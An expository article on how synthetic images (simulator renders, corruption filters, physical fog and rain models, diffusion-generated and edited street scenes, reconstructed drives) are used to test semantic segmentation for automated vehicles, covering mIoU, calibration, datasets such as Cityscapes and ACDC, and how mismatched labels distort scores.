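# Synthetic images as a test of semantic segmentation for automated vehicles: what they measure and where they mislead

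## Segmentation, reliability and the shortage of rare test images

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car, person or sky, to every pixel of an image. Automated vehicles use it to interpret the street ahead. A segmenter, the trained model that does this, may do well on a dry afternoon and badly on the same street at night, and the photographs that would expose the weakness are scarce and slow to label. Developers therefore also test on synthetic images, which may be scenes drawn by a graphics engine, photographs with artificial fog or noise added, or pictures made by a generative model. Whether a score on such images can stand in for a score on real ones depends a good deal on what the score is meant to measure, which is less settled than it appears from the common benchmarks.

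### From camera image to score

A segmenter takes one colour image as input. In Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German street scenes that much of this research relies on, each image has 2048 by 1024 pixels, or about two million. For each pixel, the network computes one number per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The class with the highest value becomes the pixel's label, and that value usually serves as the segmenter's confidence in the label.

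Further software combines the segmenter's labels with other sensor data, follows objects from frame to frame and plans the car's path, so a segmentation error matters only if it affects that plan. Labelling a patch of sky as "building" probably changes nothing, but labelling a child in the lane as "road" could be fatal. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) point out in *ACDC* that if the segmenter misses a pedestrian but reports low confidence there, the decision-making software has a chance to avoid hitting them.

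To score a segmenter one needs a mask, the reference image that gives the correct class of each pixel. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), which Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, adopted for their benchmark. For one class it is

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the pixels that both prediction and mask assign to the class, FP the pixels that only the prediction assigns to it, and FN the pixels that only the mask does. Take a pedestrian who covers 100 pixels. The segmenter labels 80 of them "person" and also labels 20 pixels of the wall behind as "person". Then TP is 80, FN is 20 and FP is 20, and the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. Plain pixel accuracy would hide all this, since 40 wrong pixels in two million still leave 99.998% correct.

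The mIoU is the mean of the IoU over all classes, and papers usually give it on a scale of 0 to 100. Cityscapes' *Benchmark Suite* pools the pixel counts over the whole test set before dividing, and excludes pixels that the annotators marked "void". Pooling favours large objects. If a segmenter outlines a pedestrian of 10,000 pixels perfectly and misses another of 100 pixels entirely, the IoU for "person" is still 0.99. Cordts and colleagues knew of this problem and added a second score that weights each pixel according to the size of its object, but the plain mIoU remains the main figure reported. The mIoU also gives every class the same weight, so a fall in one class's IoU from 0.80 to zero lowers the mIoU by about 4 points, whether the class is persons or grass verges.

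### What "reliability" covers

The field has no agreed definition of reliability. De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, measured robustness, calibration, and the ability to flag both misclassified pixels and images from outside the training conditions. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, used two categories, one for accuracy and calibration on disturbed images and one for unknown objects. *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses the word only for the quality of a model's confidence. It helps to separate four meanings when judging a synthetic test, and none of these definitions includes the fourth.

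The most familiar measure of reliability is accuracy under covariate shift, a change in how the scene looks (weather, light, country) while the set of classes stays the same. A car in fog is still labelled a car, so the same masks and mIoU apply, and one can measure how far the score drops.

Calibration is how closely a segmenter's confidence matches how often its labels are right. Of the pixels to which a well-calibrated segmenter gives a confidence of 90%, nine in ten will have the right label. A poor segmenter can still be well calibrated. One entry in the BRAVO challenge had an mIoU of only 44.9 but an average calibration error of 1.7%. SegFormer-B5, which the organisers ran as a baseline, had a higher mIoU of 67.4 but an average calibration error of 30.7%.

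Unknown objects pose a different problem because the segmenter has no correct label for them. A network trained on the 19 Cityscapes classes will assign one of those classes to a tree stump or a sleigh. At best, its confidence will be low enough to serve as a warning, but Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) note in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that networks tend to be overconfident on such objects.

A regulator or a passenger presumably cares about the frequency of dangerous errors, per hour or per kilometre of driving. Computing it requires knowing how often each condition occurs on the roads in question and which errors would change what the vehicle does, and mIoU includes neither. For example, two segmenters that each label 80% of all pedestrian pixels correctly, and never label anything else "person", both have an IoU of 0.80 for the person class. If all the pedestrians are the same size, one segmenter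 could be trimming a fifth off every pedestrian's outline while the other outlines four out of five pedestrians perfectly and misses the fifth altogether.

A good result on one of these usually doesn't predict a good result on the rest. Across the BRAVO submissions, Vu and colleagues found essentially no correlation (−0.05) between the combined score for accuracy and calibration and the score for detecting unknown objects.

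### The real datasets

Four sets of real photographs supply most of the evidence against which researchers check synthetic tests.

For Cityscapes, the baseline dataset, Cordts and colleagues drove through 50 cities, mainly in Germany, from spring to autumn. They had 5,000 images labelled in fine detail: 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for a test set whose labels they keep private. Another 20,000 images have only coarse outlines. They deliberately left out heavy rain and snow because they thought such conditions need their own datasets and methods. Even without such weather, a network they trained as a check scored 3.8 points higher on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set, which they attributed to softer light under cloud.

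ACDC, by Sakaridis and colleagues, responds to that omission. It has 4,006 images from Switzerland: 1,000 each in fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 at night, with the same 19 classes as Cityscapes. The test set contains 2,000 of them. The labelling method addresses a problem that any test in bad weather has, which is that even a person cannot read parts of the image. The team drove each route twice, once in bad conditions and once on a clear day, and used GPS to pair each bad-weather frame with a clear one of the same place. An annotator first labelled the bad-weather image alone and left blank every pixel whose class was uncertain. In a second pass, the annotator used the clear-weather photograph and the video around the frame to fill in blanks and correct mistakes. Pixels that were still unclear remained unlabelled and do not count towards the score. Pixels whose label changed between the passes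 went into a separate map of "invalid" regions.

Those invalid pixels still count in the ordinary mIoU, so a segmenter can lose points for mislabelling a kerb under snow that no person could have made out from the same image. That is arguably fair for a vehicle, since the kerb is there even when nobody can see it. The clear-weather photograph can't help the annotator label a pedestrian who was only there on the night of the recording, so for moving objects the annotator had to rely on the video.

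ACDC has no images that combine adverse conditions, because the team recorded each condition separately. The foggy drives took place by day and without rain, and there are no snowy nights. The team also kept only the stretches where the condition was intense, which makes the test hard but means that the mix of images cannot be used to estimate how often drivers meet such weather.

The Indian Driving Dataset changes the country instead. In *IDD*, Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018) labelled 10,004 images from 182 drives in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad. *Seamless Scene Segmentation* (2019) lists 6,993 for training, 981 for validation and 2,029 for testing, which is one image fewer in total. The roads have muddy edges, motorcycles with several riders, and animals. On the 16 classes that the datasets share, a segmenter trained on Cityscapes scored 76 on Cityscapes and 34 on the Indian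 images. Its IoU for traffic lights fell from 67 to 8. The dataset has no snow and covers two cities and their outskirts. It also mixes two of the meanings above, because an auto-rickshaw is both a new sight and a class that Cityscapes doesn't have. Researchers who want a pure covariate shift therefore ignore the additional classes.

The main benchmark for unknown objects is SegmentMeIfYouCan, which consists of two small datasets. RoadAnomaly21 has only 100 images, taken from the web, with 26 types of object, including animals and unusual vehicles, anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images with 31 types of object lying on the road ahead, and some of its scenes show night or snow. Chan and colleagues had at least three people review each mask. The masks label pixels only as unknown object (or obstacle), everything else, or void, so they can't be used to compute a 19-class mIoU.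 Chan and colleagues also provide 85 more obstacle images at night and in extreme weather, such as snowstorms, but left these out of their numerical experiments because the domain shift was so strong.

### How far scores fall, and the cost of finding out

Sakaridis and colleagues tested five segmenters on ACDC after training them only on Cityscapes. DeepLabv3+, a widely used network, scored 50.0 in rain, 45.7 in fog, 42.0 in snow and 25.0 at night. Over all four conditions, HRNet, a newer design, scored 35.3, while the older RefineNet scored 43.7. When both were trained on ACDC's own labels, HRNet led by 75.0 to 65.3. It is therefore risky to pick the best model from fair-weather evidence.

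De Jorge and colleagues compared older and newer segmenters trained on Cityscapes by testing them on the Indian and adverse-weather images. The older ones were built on the ResNet network, and most of the newer ones were transformers. From Cityscapes to ACDC, the mIoU error (100 minus the mIoU) roughly tripled for the older models and roughly doubled for the newer ones. The calibration error grew about fortyfold for all of them, probably in part because it was small on Cityscapes. The newer segmenters were therefore more robust but not better calibrated, though this finding is limited to the models of 2023. In the BRAVO challenge a year later, several entries built on DINOv2, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, had calibration errors near 2% without any correction.

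The best accuracy figures have also changed. The top result in the 2021 paper was HRNet's 75.0 on ACDC, compared with its 80.4 on Cityscapes. *Domain Adaptation on Cityscapes to ACDC*, a community-run list of published results, includes a December 2024 method called SoRA at 78.8. That list covers models adapted from Cityscapes, not models trained on ACDC's labels, and it is weak evidence for a record because volunteers maintain it. Even so, the 2021 figures should not be treated as the state of the art in 2026.

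Real tests of this kind take a long time to prepare. Labelling and checking one Cityscapes image took more than an hour and a half on average, and one ACDC image took 3.3 hours. At that rate, the 4,006 images in ACDC would take one person about 13,000 hours, or seven or eight years of full-time work. Semi-automatic tools have since cut the time for common urban classes, according to the survey *Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023). It is less clear whether they help as much on a dark, wet image where the annotator can hardly see the kerb. The masks are also somewhat noisy. When two annotators labelled the same 30 Cityscapes images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels, or 98% after leaving out those that either had labelled void.

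Images of rare driving conditions are hard to collect. Among the 10,000 labelled images of BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, Sakaridis and colleagues found 1,346 with fog, night, rain or snow, of which only 23 showed fog. A campaign to collect images of floods, or of a building on fire beside the road, is hardly practical. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) start from this shortage in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, which shares its main title with de Jorge's paper. They add that photographs of strange objects on the road are rare unless someone puts the objects there.

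### Three uses of a synthetic test

The obvious remedy is to make the missing images. What one may conclude from them depends on the use.

A team with ten candidate segmenters may only want to know which is best at night. Synthetic scores are enough for this if they put the models in the same order as real scores would, even if every score is 15 points too high. Loiseau and colleagues, who compared 40 segmenters on generated and real images, argue for this use. They propose the synthetic test as a first step to weed out weak prototypes before anyone pays for real data. They also imagine generated images one day replacing real validation altogether, but a correct ranking would not be enough to justify that.

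Finding failures means looking for scenes that a given segmenter gets wrong. For this purpose, its errors on synthetic images have to recur on matching real ones. If they don't, the test has raised a false alarm, and an engineer wastes time on a fault that exists only in the rendering. False confidence, where the segmenter passes the synthetic scene but fails the real one, is worse because nobody looks for the fault.

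Estimating a failure rate is the most demanding use of synthetic images. Suppose three segmenters miss a pedestrian in 4, 6 and 9 of every 100 real night images, but in only 1, 2 and 3 of every 100 synthetic ones. The synthetic images rank the segmenters correctly but understate their miss rates by a factor of three or four, and testing on more images from the same source would not reveal the error.

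All of these uses face the problem of the domain gap, which is any difference between synthetic and real images that can change a model's behaviour. The difference may be in appearance (the fog has the wrong texture), content (the generated street has the layout of a German city, whatever the prompt asked for) or labelling (the mask shows a car where the generator painted a bush). People can't judge the gap's effect just by looking at the images, because an obvious difference may leave the segmenter's output unchanged while one they can't see may ruin it. Chan and colleagues dismissed the synthetic anomalies in earlier benchmarks as unrealistic and unrepresentative. Loiseau and colleagues reply that generative models have since become good enough for meaningful tests. Real datasets also have gaps between them. The Cityscapes team recorded with an automotive stereo camera and the ACDC team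 with a GoPro in another country, so some of the drop in performance from one to the other may be unrelated to the weather.

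## How synthetic test images are made

A test image is of little use without a mask, and methods for making synthetic street images differ most in where the mask comes from. A graphics engine can produce the mask along with the image. Filters and weather models alter a labelled photograph and keep its original mask, while some generative models start from a mask and generate a new street image to match it. Newer methods that rebuild a recorded drive in 3D, or predict video frame by frame, often supply no mask.

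### Rendering in a graphics engine

A graphics engine renders an image from a 3D scene made up of shapes, surface textures, lights and a virtual camera. For each pixel, it calculates which surface the camera would see and how much light that surface sends back. Because the engine has already recorded which object fills each pixel, it can also output a mask of the objects' classes with almost no extra work.

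Several driving datasets come from CARLA, an open-source simulator. According to *CARLA* (2017), its developers built it on the game engine Unreal Engine 4, laid out the roads, placed houses and plants by hand, and marked where cars and pedestrians may appear. The simulator gives each object a class tag when creating it, which is why *SELMA* (2022), a dataset made with CARLA, describes the labels as exact. However, the first release of CARLA had 12 classes, with one for all vehicles and none for sky, so anyone using it to test a segmenter with the 19 Cityscapes classes would have had to merge classes before computing a score.

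That release offered nine kinds of weather, at midday or sunset. Later versions let users set the weather with numbers instead. For heavy rain, *A Novel MLLM-based Approach for Autonomous Driving in Different Weather Conditions* (2024) sets cloudiness to 80, precipitation to 70, wetness to 80 and the sun's altitude to 45 degrees. For fog, it sets fog density to 70 and precipitation to 5. A tester can therefore change one condition and keep the others fixed, which is impossible when filming real roads. But a precipitation of 70 is a program setting, not a rate in millimetres per hour, so it is hard to say how often real drivers meet equivalent rain.

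*SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) used these controls to make 2.5 million labelled frames in eight virtual locations, with graded cloud, rain, fog, time of day and traffic. In 600 of the sequences, the conditions change during the drive, for example from day to night and back. A segmenter trained on clear daytime frames scored an mIoU of 83.6 in clear daytime conditions, 79.4 under overcast skies, 62.4 in fog, 54.6 in rain and 42.8 at night. The training and test frames came from the same simulator, so the look of computer graphics can't explain the drop. When a segmenter trained on photographs is tested on foggy rendered streets, both the fog and the graphics can lower its score. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to compare its scores on the same rendered street in fog and in clear air.

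The measured harm of bad light depends partly on the rendering engine. In *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* (2016), Gaidon, Wang and colleagues created Virtual KITTI by cloning real drives from KITTI, an older driving dataset, as virtual worlds and then changing the weather while keeping everything else the same. When *Virtual KITTI 2* (2020) repeated the exercise with a new version of these worlds, changes in lighting had a smaller effect on the same object tracker. These results are for tracking, but there is no obvious reason why segmentation would be unaffected. *Mixing Real and Synthetic Data to Enhance Neural Network Training* (2020) describes SYNTHIA, a virtual city made with the Unity engine, which allows a similar comparison because its sequences show the same scenes in different seasons.

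Commercial games have much richer worlds than research simulators, but their code is closed and their objects have no readable class tags. In *Playing for Data*, Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) got around these problems in Grand Theft Auto V by placing software between the game and the graphics hardware and recording every 40th frame. The game draws each surface from a mesh (its shape), a texture (the picture on it) and a shader (the small program that computes its look). They rendered each recorded frame twice, once normally and once with ID numbers for the mesh, texture and shader in place of colours. Neighbouring pixels with the same three IDs form a patch, and a patch almost never contains more than one kind of object.

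A person then clicked on a patch and chose its class, and the software copied that choice to every patch with the same ingredients in all the other frames. Labeling 25,000 images took 49 hours, or about seven seconds each, compared with an hour and a half for a Cityscapes image. The graphics pipeline therefore supplies the outlines in this dataset, usually called GTA5, and people supply the classes. The team made it for training, and its use for testing is limited because, as Sun and colleagues point out, outsiders have little access to the low-level controls of a game engine, so nobody can render the same junction again in thicker fog.

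### Fixed corruptions

A corruption is a change to a photograph's pixel values, made by a short program that follows a fixed recipe. It needs no 3D scene and leaves the image size unchanged. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the standard with a benchmark for image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), lists 15 types of corruption at five severities each, or 75 in all.

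In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) later applied all 15 of the same programs to the street scenes in the Cityscapes validation set. The programs simulate three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in brightness, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. The simulations can be crude. The frost program, for example, lays a randomly chosen, partly transparent picture of frost over the photograph.

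The severity number sets how strongly a filter alters the image, but severity 3 of the fog filter doesn't correspond to any particular visibility in metres, and severity 3 of blur may not be as hard as severity 3 of snow. Agnihotri and colleagues used only severity 3, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong for the task. This is a sensible way to get a test that separates models, but because the testers chose the difficulty, the resulting mIoU is weak evidence of how a model would perform in real fog.

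Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, thought the standard filters lacked realism and added effects that real cameras produce. Their noise is stronger in dark pixels than in bright ones. Their lens blur, computed with optical design software, grows towards the edges of the image. They tested each segmenter on almost 400,000 images, using 19 corruptions and three datasets.

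Kamann and Rother's best version of DeepLabv3+ lost much less accuracy with the more realistic filters than with the standard ones. It scored 78.6 on clean Cityscapes images, 50.2 with camera-like noise and 14.9 with standard Gaussian noise (both noise scores are averages over the three lowest severities). Ordinary Gaussian blur lowered its score by 18 points, and lens blur by only 2. They did not match the filters for strength, so part of the difference may arise because one recipe adds more noise than the other. Still, someone who tested only the standard noise would have concluded that a slightly grainy image makes this segmenter fail.

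The filtered image keeps the photograph's original mask. This works as long as the filter doesn't move any objects. When Kamann and Rother imitated the barrel distortion of a lens, which does move them, they bent the mask along with the image. The filters have no information about the scene. The standard fog filter doesn't take distance into account, so it can't hide a car 100 metres away while leaving one at 10 metres visible, and the snow filter doesn't put any snow on the road.

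### Fog and rain from physical models

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added the missing distances. They used the standard optical model of daytime fog, which computes the foggy colour I of each pixel x as

I(x) = R(x) · t(x) + L · (1 − t(x)), where t(x) = exp(−β · ℓ(x)).

R(x) is the pixel's colour in the clear photograph. L is the atmospheric light, or airlight, the daylight that fog scatters into the camera and that makes fog look grey. The transmission t(x) is the share of the scene's own light that reaches the camera. It decreases with the distance ℓ(x) at a rate set by the attenuation coefficient β.

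For example, fog might have β = 0.02 per metre and an airlight of 200 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, and a pedestrian's dark coat might have a brightness of 40. At 10 metres, t is exp(−0.2), or 0.82, so the coat's pixel becomes 40 × 0.82 + 200 × 0.18, or about 69. At 100 metres, t is exp(−2), or 0.14, and the pixel becomes about 178, close to the grey of the fog. Contrast probably matters more to a segmenter than brightness. If the pedestrian stands right in front of a wall with a brightness of 120, the difference of 80 between coat and wall shrinks to 65 at 10 metres and to 11 at 100 metres.

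Meteorologists define visibility as the greatest distance at which at least 5% of the light still gets through. This distance is 2.996/β, or 150 metres in the example. So β, unlike a severity level, has a physical meaning and can be compared with weather records. Sakaridis and colleagues made five versions of their dataset, Foggy Cityscapes, with visibilities from about 600 metres down to 50.

The fog equation is easy to apply, but the distance map it needs is hard to make. Software can estimate depth from the stereo image pairs in Cityscapes, but the estimates have large holes and errors. Sakaridis and colleagues first discarded depth values where the two images disagreed in colour. They then divided each photograph into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fitted a flat plane to each patch that had enough good depth values. They gave each remaining patch the plane of a nearby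 patch of similar colour. After converting depth to distance and distance to transmission, they smoothed the result so that its edges followed those in the photograph. Without these steps, fog can spill over the outline of a car, and a segmenter might make mistakes because of the misplaced edge rather than the fog.

Most Cityscapes images show a clear sky, and fog over sharp shadows looks wrong, so the team kept only images with an overcast sky. They also required that the program had taken the airlight from a pixel labelled "sky". Of the 3,475 finely labelled training and validation images, 550 met both conditions, and only 52 of these came from the validation set. The team left the mask of each photograph unchanged.

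One can also apply the equation to rendered scenes, where distances are exact. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) did this and judged its fog far more realistic than that of Foggy Cityscapes. But in a scene without clouds, the program used a patch of blue sky as the airlight, so the fog came out bluish. Both datasets rely on a single airlight for the whole image, so the equation can't produce a foggy night, when each headlight and street lamp lights up the fog around it.

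Rain is harder to add because much of its effect is on the ground. Older programs draw streaks and perhaps some fog over a photograph but leave the road dry. The program in *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) first mirrors the upper part of the picture onto the road and blurs the reflection, as wet asphalt would. It then adds puddles with irregular outlines from a random pattern, fog from the same kind of scattering equation, and finally ten layers of streaks that grow shorter and fainter with distance. The user can choose among ten intensities. The program doesn't simulate where water collects, so a puddle may well lie where the real road is highest.

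The program uses SegFormer, a pretrained segmentation model, to find the ground and a second network to estimate depth. Errors in SegFormer's output can therefore misplace the reflections, and testing SegFormer itself on these images would be slightly circular. Using the ground-truth masks would avoid this on Cityscapes.

### Learned translation, and generating a street from a mask

Learned models pick up the look of rain or darkness from examples, so they need no equation for the weather. An older type is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images, a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. TSIT is a GAN that translates a photograph into the style of another picture, such as a night scene. Loiseau and colleagues, who used TSIT for comparison, note that it requires real images of the target condition for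 training. It is therefore little help with conditions nobody has photographed. GANs can also add things in the wrong place. Tijink and colleagues found that TPSeNCE, a GAN for rain, sometimes put puddles outside the ground area, and they discarded such pictures before showing its output to human judges.

Most of the recent work uses diffusion models. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how they work. In training, a program adds random noise to real images in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to predict the noise at each step. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, removes some of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats this until a clean picture remains. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion also give the network a written description,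 the prompt, at every step, so that a prompt such as "a street in snow" produces a picture of a snowy street.

A prompt can't specify where every kerb runs, though, so an image made from a prompt alone has no matching mask. ControlNet, an add-on to Stable Diffusion, solves this problem. It freezes Stable Diffusion's weights, so further training doesn't change them, and attaches a trainable copy of the encoder, the first half of the network. The copy takes an extra input, such as a mask, and its output steers the frozen network. Only the copy has to learn to put a car where the mask has one, while the frozen network keeps its ability to draw snow or darkness.

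Loiseau and colleagues built their test, which later papers call GenVal, on this combination. They trained a ControlNet on the Cityscapes training images over a frozen Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each example consisted of a photograph, its mask and a caption from an automatic captioning tool, and the network had to reconstruct the photograph from the other two. All these photographs show ordinary daytime streets. To make a test image, they then proceeded as follows:

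1. They took a mask from the Cityscapes validation set, cropped it to a square and shrank it to 512 by 512 pixels. In shrinking it they copied the nearest pixel's class instead of averaging, since the average of two class numbers would be the number of some third, unrelated class.
2. They took the caption of the photograph that belongs to the mask and added the condition, for example "in night" or "in snow".
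3. Starting from pure noise, they ran 25 denoising steps, with the mask and the prompt steering each one. This took about four seconds on an ordinary graphics card.
4. They paired the new image with the mask from the first step and scored segmenters on it as usual.

At that speed, generating one image for each of the 500 validation masks takes little more than half an hour. The method requires no photographs of the target condition and no knowledge of optics. Loiseau and colleagues also generated flooded streets, roads covered in autumn leaves and a building on fire by changing the text prompt. They used inpainting, a related technique that repaints only part of an image, to put unknown objects into Cityscapes scenes.

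The method still depends on real data. Stable Diffusion learned from a very large collection of images, and conditions that were rare in that collection may come out poorly. The masks describe German streets in daylight, so a generated night scene has as many pedestrians and parked bicycles as the original daytime scene. The square crop also discards half the original image and halves the resolution of the rest, so a pedestrian who was 20 pixels wide is now only 10. Tests on these images might therefore miss or exaggerate failures on small, distant objects.

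The mask and the prompt can also conflict. In a smaller experiment with SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion that produces images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, Loiseau and colleagues had to tune the strength of each input to get images that followed both, and settled on 0.65 for the mask and 10 for the prompt. Presumably, too much weight on the mask would give an accurate street layout with hardly any snow, while too much on the prompt would give convincing snow but put cars in the wrong places. The image would then no longer match its mask, and a segmenter that labeled it correctly would be marked wrong where the two differ.

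### Editing a real photograph

A diffusion model can also edit a real photograph, changing only the weather or the light. In *Cityscape-Adverse*, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) did this with CosXLEdit, a model that follows written instructions such as "change the weather to rainy". The model needed no further training, and the images kept the full Cityscapes resolution. The team made eight versions of each of the 500 validation images: spring, autumn, snow, rain, fog, bright sun, night and dawn. People then checked the 4,000 results and discarded 80 failures, mostly autumn and fog scenes. They gave more weight to objects staying in place than to the weather looking fully real, so the set still contains some odd colours.

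Editing a photograph should preserve more of the original scene than GenVal does. In GenVal, ControlNet receives only class regions and a caption. If the photograph showed a red van in front of a bakery, the generated image may show a white van in front of a blank wall, provided that the shapes fit. An edited image should still show the red van and the bakery, so an engineer can run a segmenter on the photograph and its night version and look for errors that appear only at night. With a generated night image, such an error may come from the unfamiliar van instead of the darkness. Generating a daytime image from the same mask as a control would help, but the van in it would be different again.

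Editing therefore seems the better choice for finding failures, as long as the edit changes nothing else, but it often does. Yin and colleagues call unwanted changes outside the intended area "edits leakage", for example when changing a car's colour also alters the pixels around the car. Their method, Gen4Seg, first works backwards from the photograph to the noise that would have produced it. It then denoises that noise in two parallel runs. One run reproduces the photograph, and the other follows the altered description but reuses intermediate results from the first to preserve the layout. A mask confines the change to the chosen object, and a ControlNet keeps the outlines in place.

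Gen4Seg can also move or resize an object and fill the gap it leaves, which the weather edits of Suryanto and colleagues do not do. Yin and colleagues used it to build benchmarks from two general photo collections, not driving data, so it is not yet known how well the method works on images of crowded streets.

### Reconstructed drives and video world models

The newest approaches, known as neural reconstruction, fit a 3D model to video of a real drive, using the camera's position for every frame and often laser measurements of distance. The model may be a neural network that returns the colour and density of any point in space (a neural radiance field) or a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs (Gaussian splatting). A program repeatedly renders the model from the recorded camera positions and adjusts it to better match the real frames. A developer can then shift the camera into the next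 lane or remove a parked car and render new frames.

The result is a copy of a real street, including details no artist would have modelled, such as posters and cracked kerbs. Quality tends to fall as the virtual camera leaves the recorded path, because the recording has little or no information about the surfaces that come into view. The model also includes the light and weather of the recording, so turning a sunny day into a rainy night requires further editing. RainyGS and WeatherEdit are two attempts to add weather to such reconstructions. Tijink and colleagues left both out of their comparison of rain methods because neither method's code was public.

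A recording has no class tags either. People can label some of the frames and use the 3D model to transfer the labels to new views, which saves work but repeats any mistake in every new view. They can also run a segmenter on the rendered frames and treat its output as the mask. The test then measures agreement with that segmenter, which may well fail in the same places as the one being tested.

Video world models are generative models trained on large amounts of driving video to predict the next frames from the previous ones. They do not need a 3D reconstruction of a particular street. Many also accept as input the vehicle's steering and speed, a text prompt or a rough plan of where other road users should be. In 2025 and 2026, developers promoted them mainly for testing whole driving systems, because the video can change when the simulated car brakes or turns.

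Video world models produce video without masks, so their output has the same weakness for segmentation as a recording. A plan of the traffic may give each vehicle's approximate position, but calculating IoU requires its outline to the pixel. Frame-by-frame prediction also doesn't guarantee that a cyclist who disappears behind a van will look the same when they reappear. These models may be useful for finding scenes worth a closer look, but someone would still have to label the frames before an mIoU could mean much.

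### The routes side by side

| Route | What the tester can control | Real data needed | How exact the labels are | What is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering in a simulator (CARLA, SHIFT) | Scene, traffic, camera, weather and time of day, one at a time | None for making the images | Exact, but the class list may differ from that of the segmenter | Anything nobody has modelled in 3D |
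| Frames from a commercial game (GTA5) | Little beyond where to play | None for making the images | Exact outlines; people choose the classes | Repeating a scene under other conditions |
| Fixed corruptions | Type and severity | Labelled photographs | As good as the photograph's mask if no object moves | Effects that depend on distance; wet or snow-covered roads |
| Physical weather models | Visibility or rain intensity | Labelled photographs with measured or estimated distances | As good as the photograph's mask | Foggy nights; conditions without a usable model |
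| Translation with a GAN (TSIT) | The target style | Labelled photographs and real images of the target condition | Good only if the objects stay in place | Conditions nobody has photographed |
| Generation from a mask (GenVal) | Layout, through the mask; conditions, through the prompt | Ordinary labelled photographs and a pretrained generator | Good only where the generator follows the mask | Fine detail at a distance; conditions the generator draws badly |
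| Editing a photograph (Cityscape-Adverse) | Conditions, through a written instruction | Labelled photographs and a pretrained editing model | Good only if the edit doesn't leak | New street layouts |
| Neural reconstruction | Camera path and the position of some objects | A recorded drive with camera positions | Approximate, carried over from labelled frames or taken from a segmenter | Views far from the recorded path; other weather without an extra method |
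| Video world models | Driving actions, prompt and sometimes a traffic plan | Large amounts of driving video | No pixel labels unless someone adds them | Exact control over every object |

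## Whether the labels still match the images

A segmenter loses points wherever a generated or edited image departs from its inherited mask, even if it labels the image correctly. The loss depends mostly on the size of the objects.

### What a perfect segmenter would score

Suppose a segmenter never makes a mistake, and a generator draws a car 100 pixels wide, but 5 pixels to the right of its place in the mask. The segmenter labels the car where it appears. Prediction and mask overlap on 95 columns of pixels and together cover 105, so the IoU for this car is 95/105, or 0.90. If the generator draws a pole 6 pixels wide and 2 pixels off, the overlap is 4 columns out of 8, and the IoU is 0.50. For an upright object of width w and a smaller sideways shift d,

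IoU = (w − d) / (w + d).

Poles, traffic lights, signs and distant pedestrians therefore lose the most IoU, while road and sky lose almost none. If three of the 19 Cityscapes classes could reach an IoU of only 0.50 and the others were unaffected, the highest possible mIoU would be 0.92. Low resolution makes this worse. At GenVal's halved resolution, the same pole is only 3 pixels wide, so a one-pixel shift reduces its IoU to 0.50.

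This can distort rankings because precise segmenters lose more than sloppy ones. For example, a sloppy segmenter might paint every pole two pixels too wide on each side. On a real photograph, it covers 10 columns where the mask has 6, for an IoU of 0.60, while a perfect segmenter gets 1.00. On the image with the shifted pole, the sloppy segmenter's 10 columns still include all 6 in the mask, so it scores 0.60 again, but the perfect segmenter falls to 0.50 and ranks below it. Real drawing errors vary in size, and most segmenters are neither perfect nor that sloppy, so a complete reversal is probably rare.

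### Missing objects, invented objects and leaks

A generator can also leave an object out. If the masks contain ten pedestrians of equal size and the generator omits one, a perfect segmenter's IoU for "person" is 0.90. If the generator instead adds an eleventh pedestrian on the sidewalk, the IoU is 10/11, or 0.91. A segmenter that misses the extra pedestrian and labels the spot "sidewalk" matches the mask, so its error is scored as correct.

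In *FreeMask*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) generated images from masks to train segmenters on general photo collections. Even attractive images had regions that did not match their masks, and adding more unfiltered images did not steadily improve the segmenters and sometimes made them worse. The researchers still argue that generating an image from a mask gives more accurate labels, especially at object borders, than having a segmenter predict labels for a finished image. Yin and colleagues found artefacts particularly along object borders, which can be consistent with the *FreeMask* argument because predicted labels may be even worse.

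Yin and colleagues also report that GenVal changes the layout of the original street, which they attribute to its using only a mask and text. Their evidence is a set of example images, and they were promoting a competing method. A changed layout makes labels wrong only where the change crosses a border between two classes, because a house with different windows is still "building". Loiseau and colleagues found that scores for poles on synthetic images track those on real images poorly in snow but well at night, so thin outlines alone can't explain the poor match in snow.

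The unknown objects that GenVal paints into Cityscapes scenes have no mask beforehand. Loiseau and colleagues used the diffusion model to paint each object and another model, Grounded Segment Anything, to find its outline from the object's name. They then added noise to the finished picture and removed the noise to smooth the join. This last step redraws the object after its mask is fixed, so it might shift the outline slightly.

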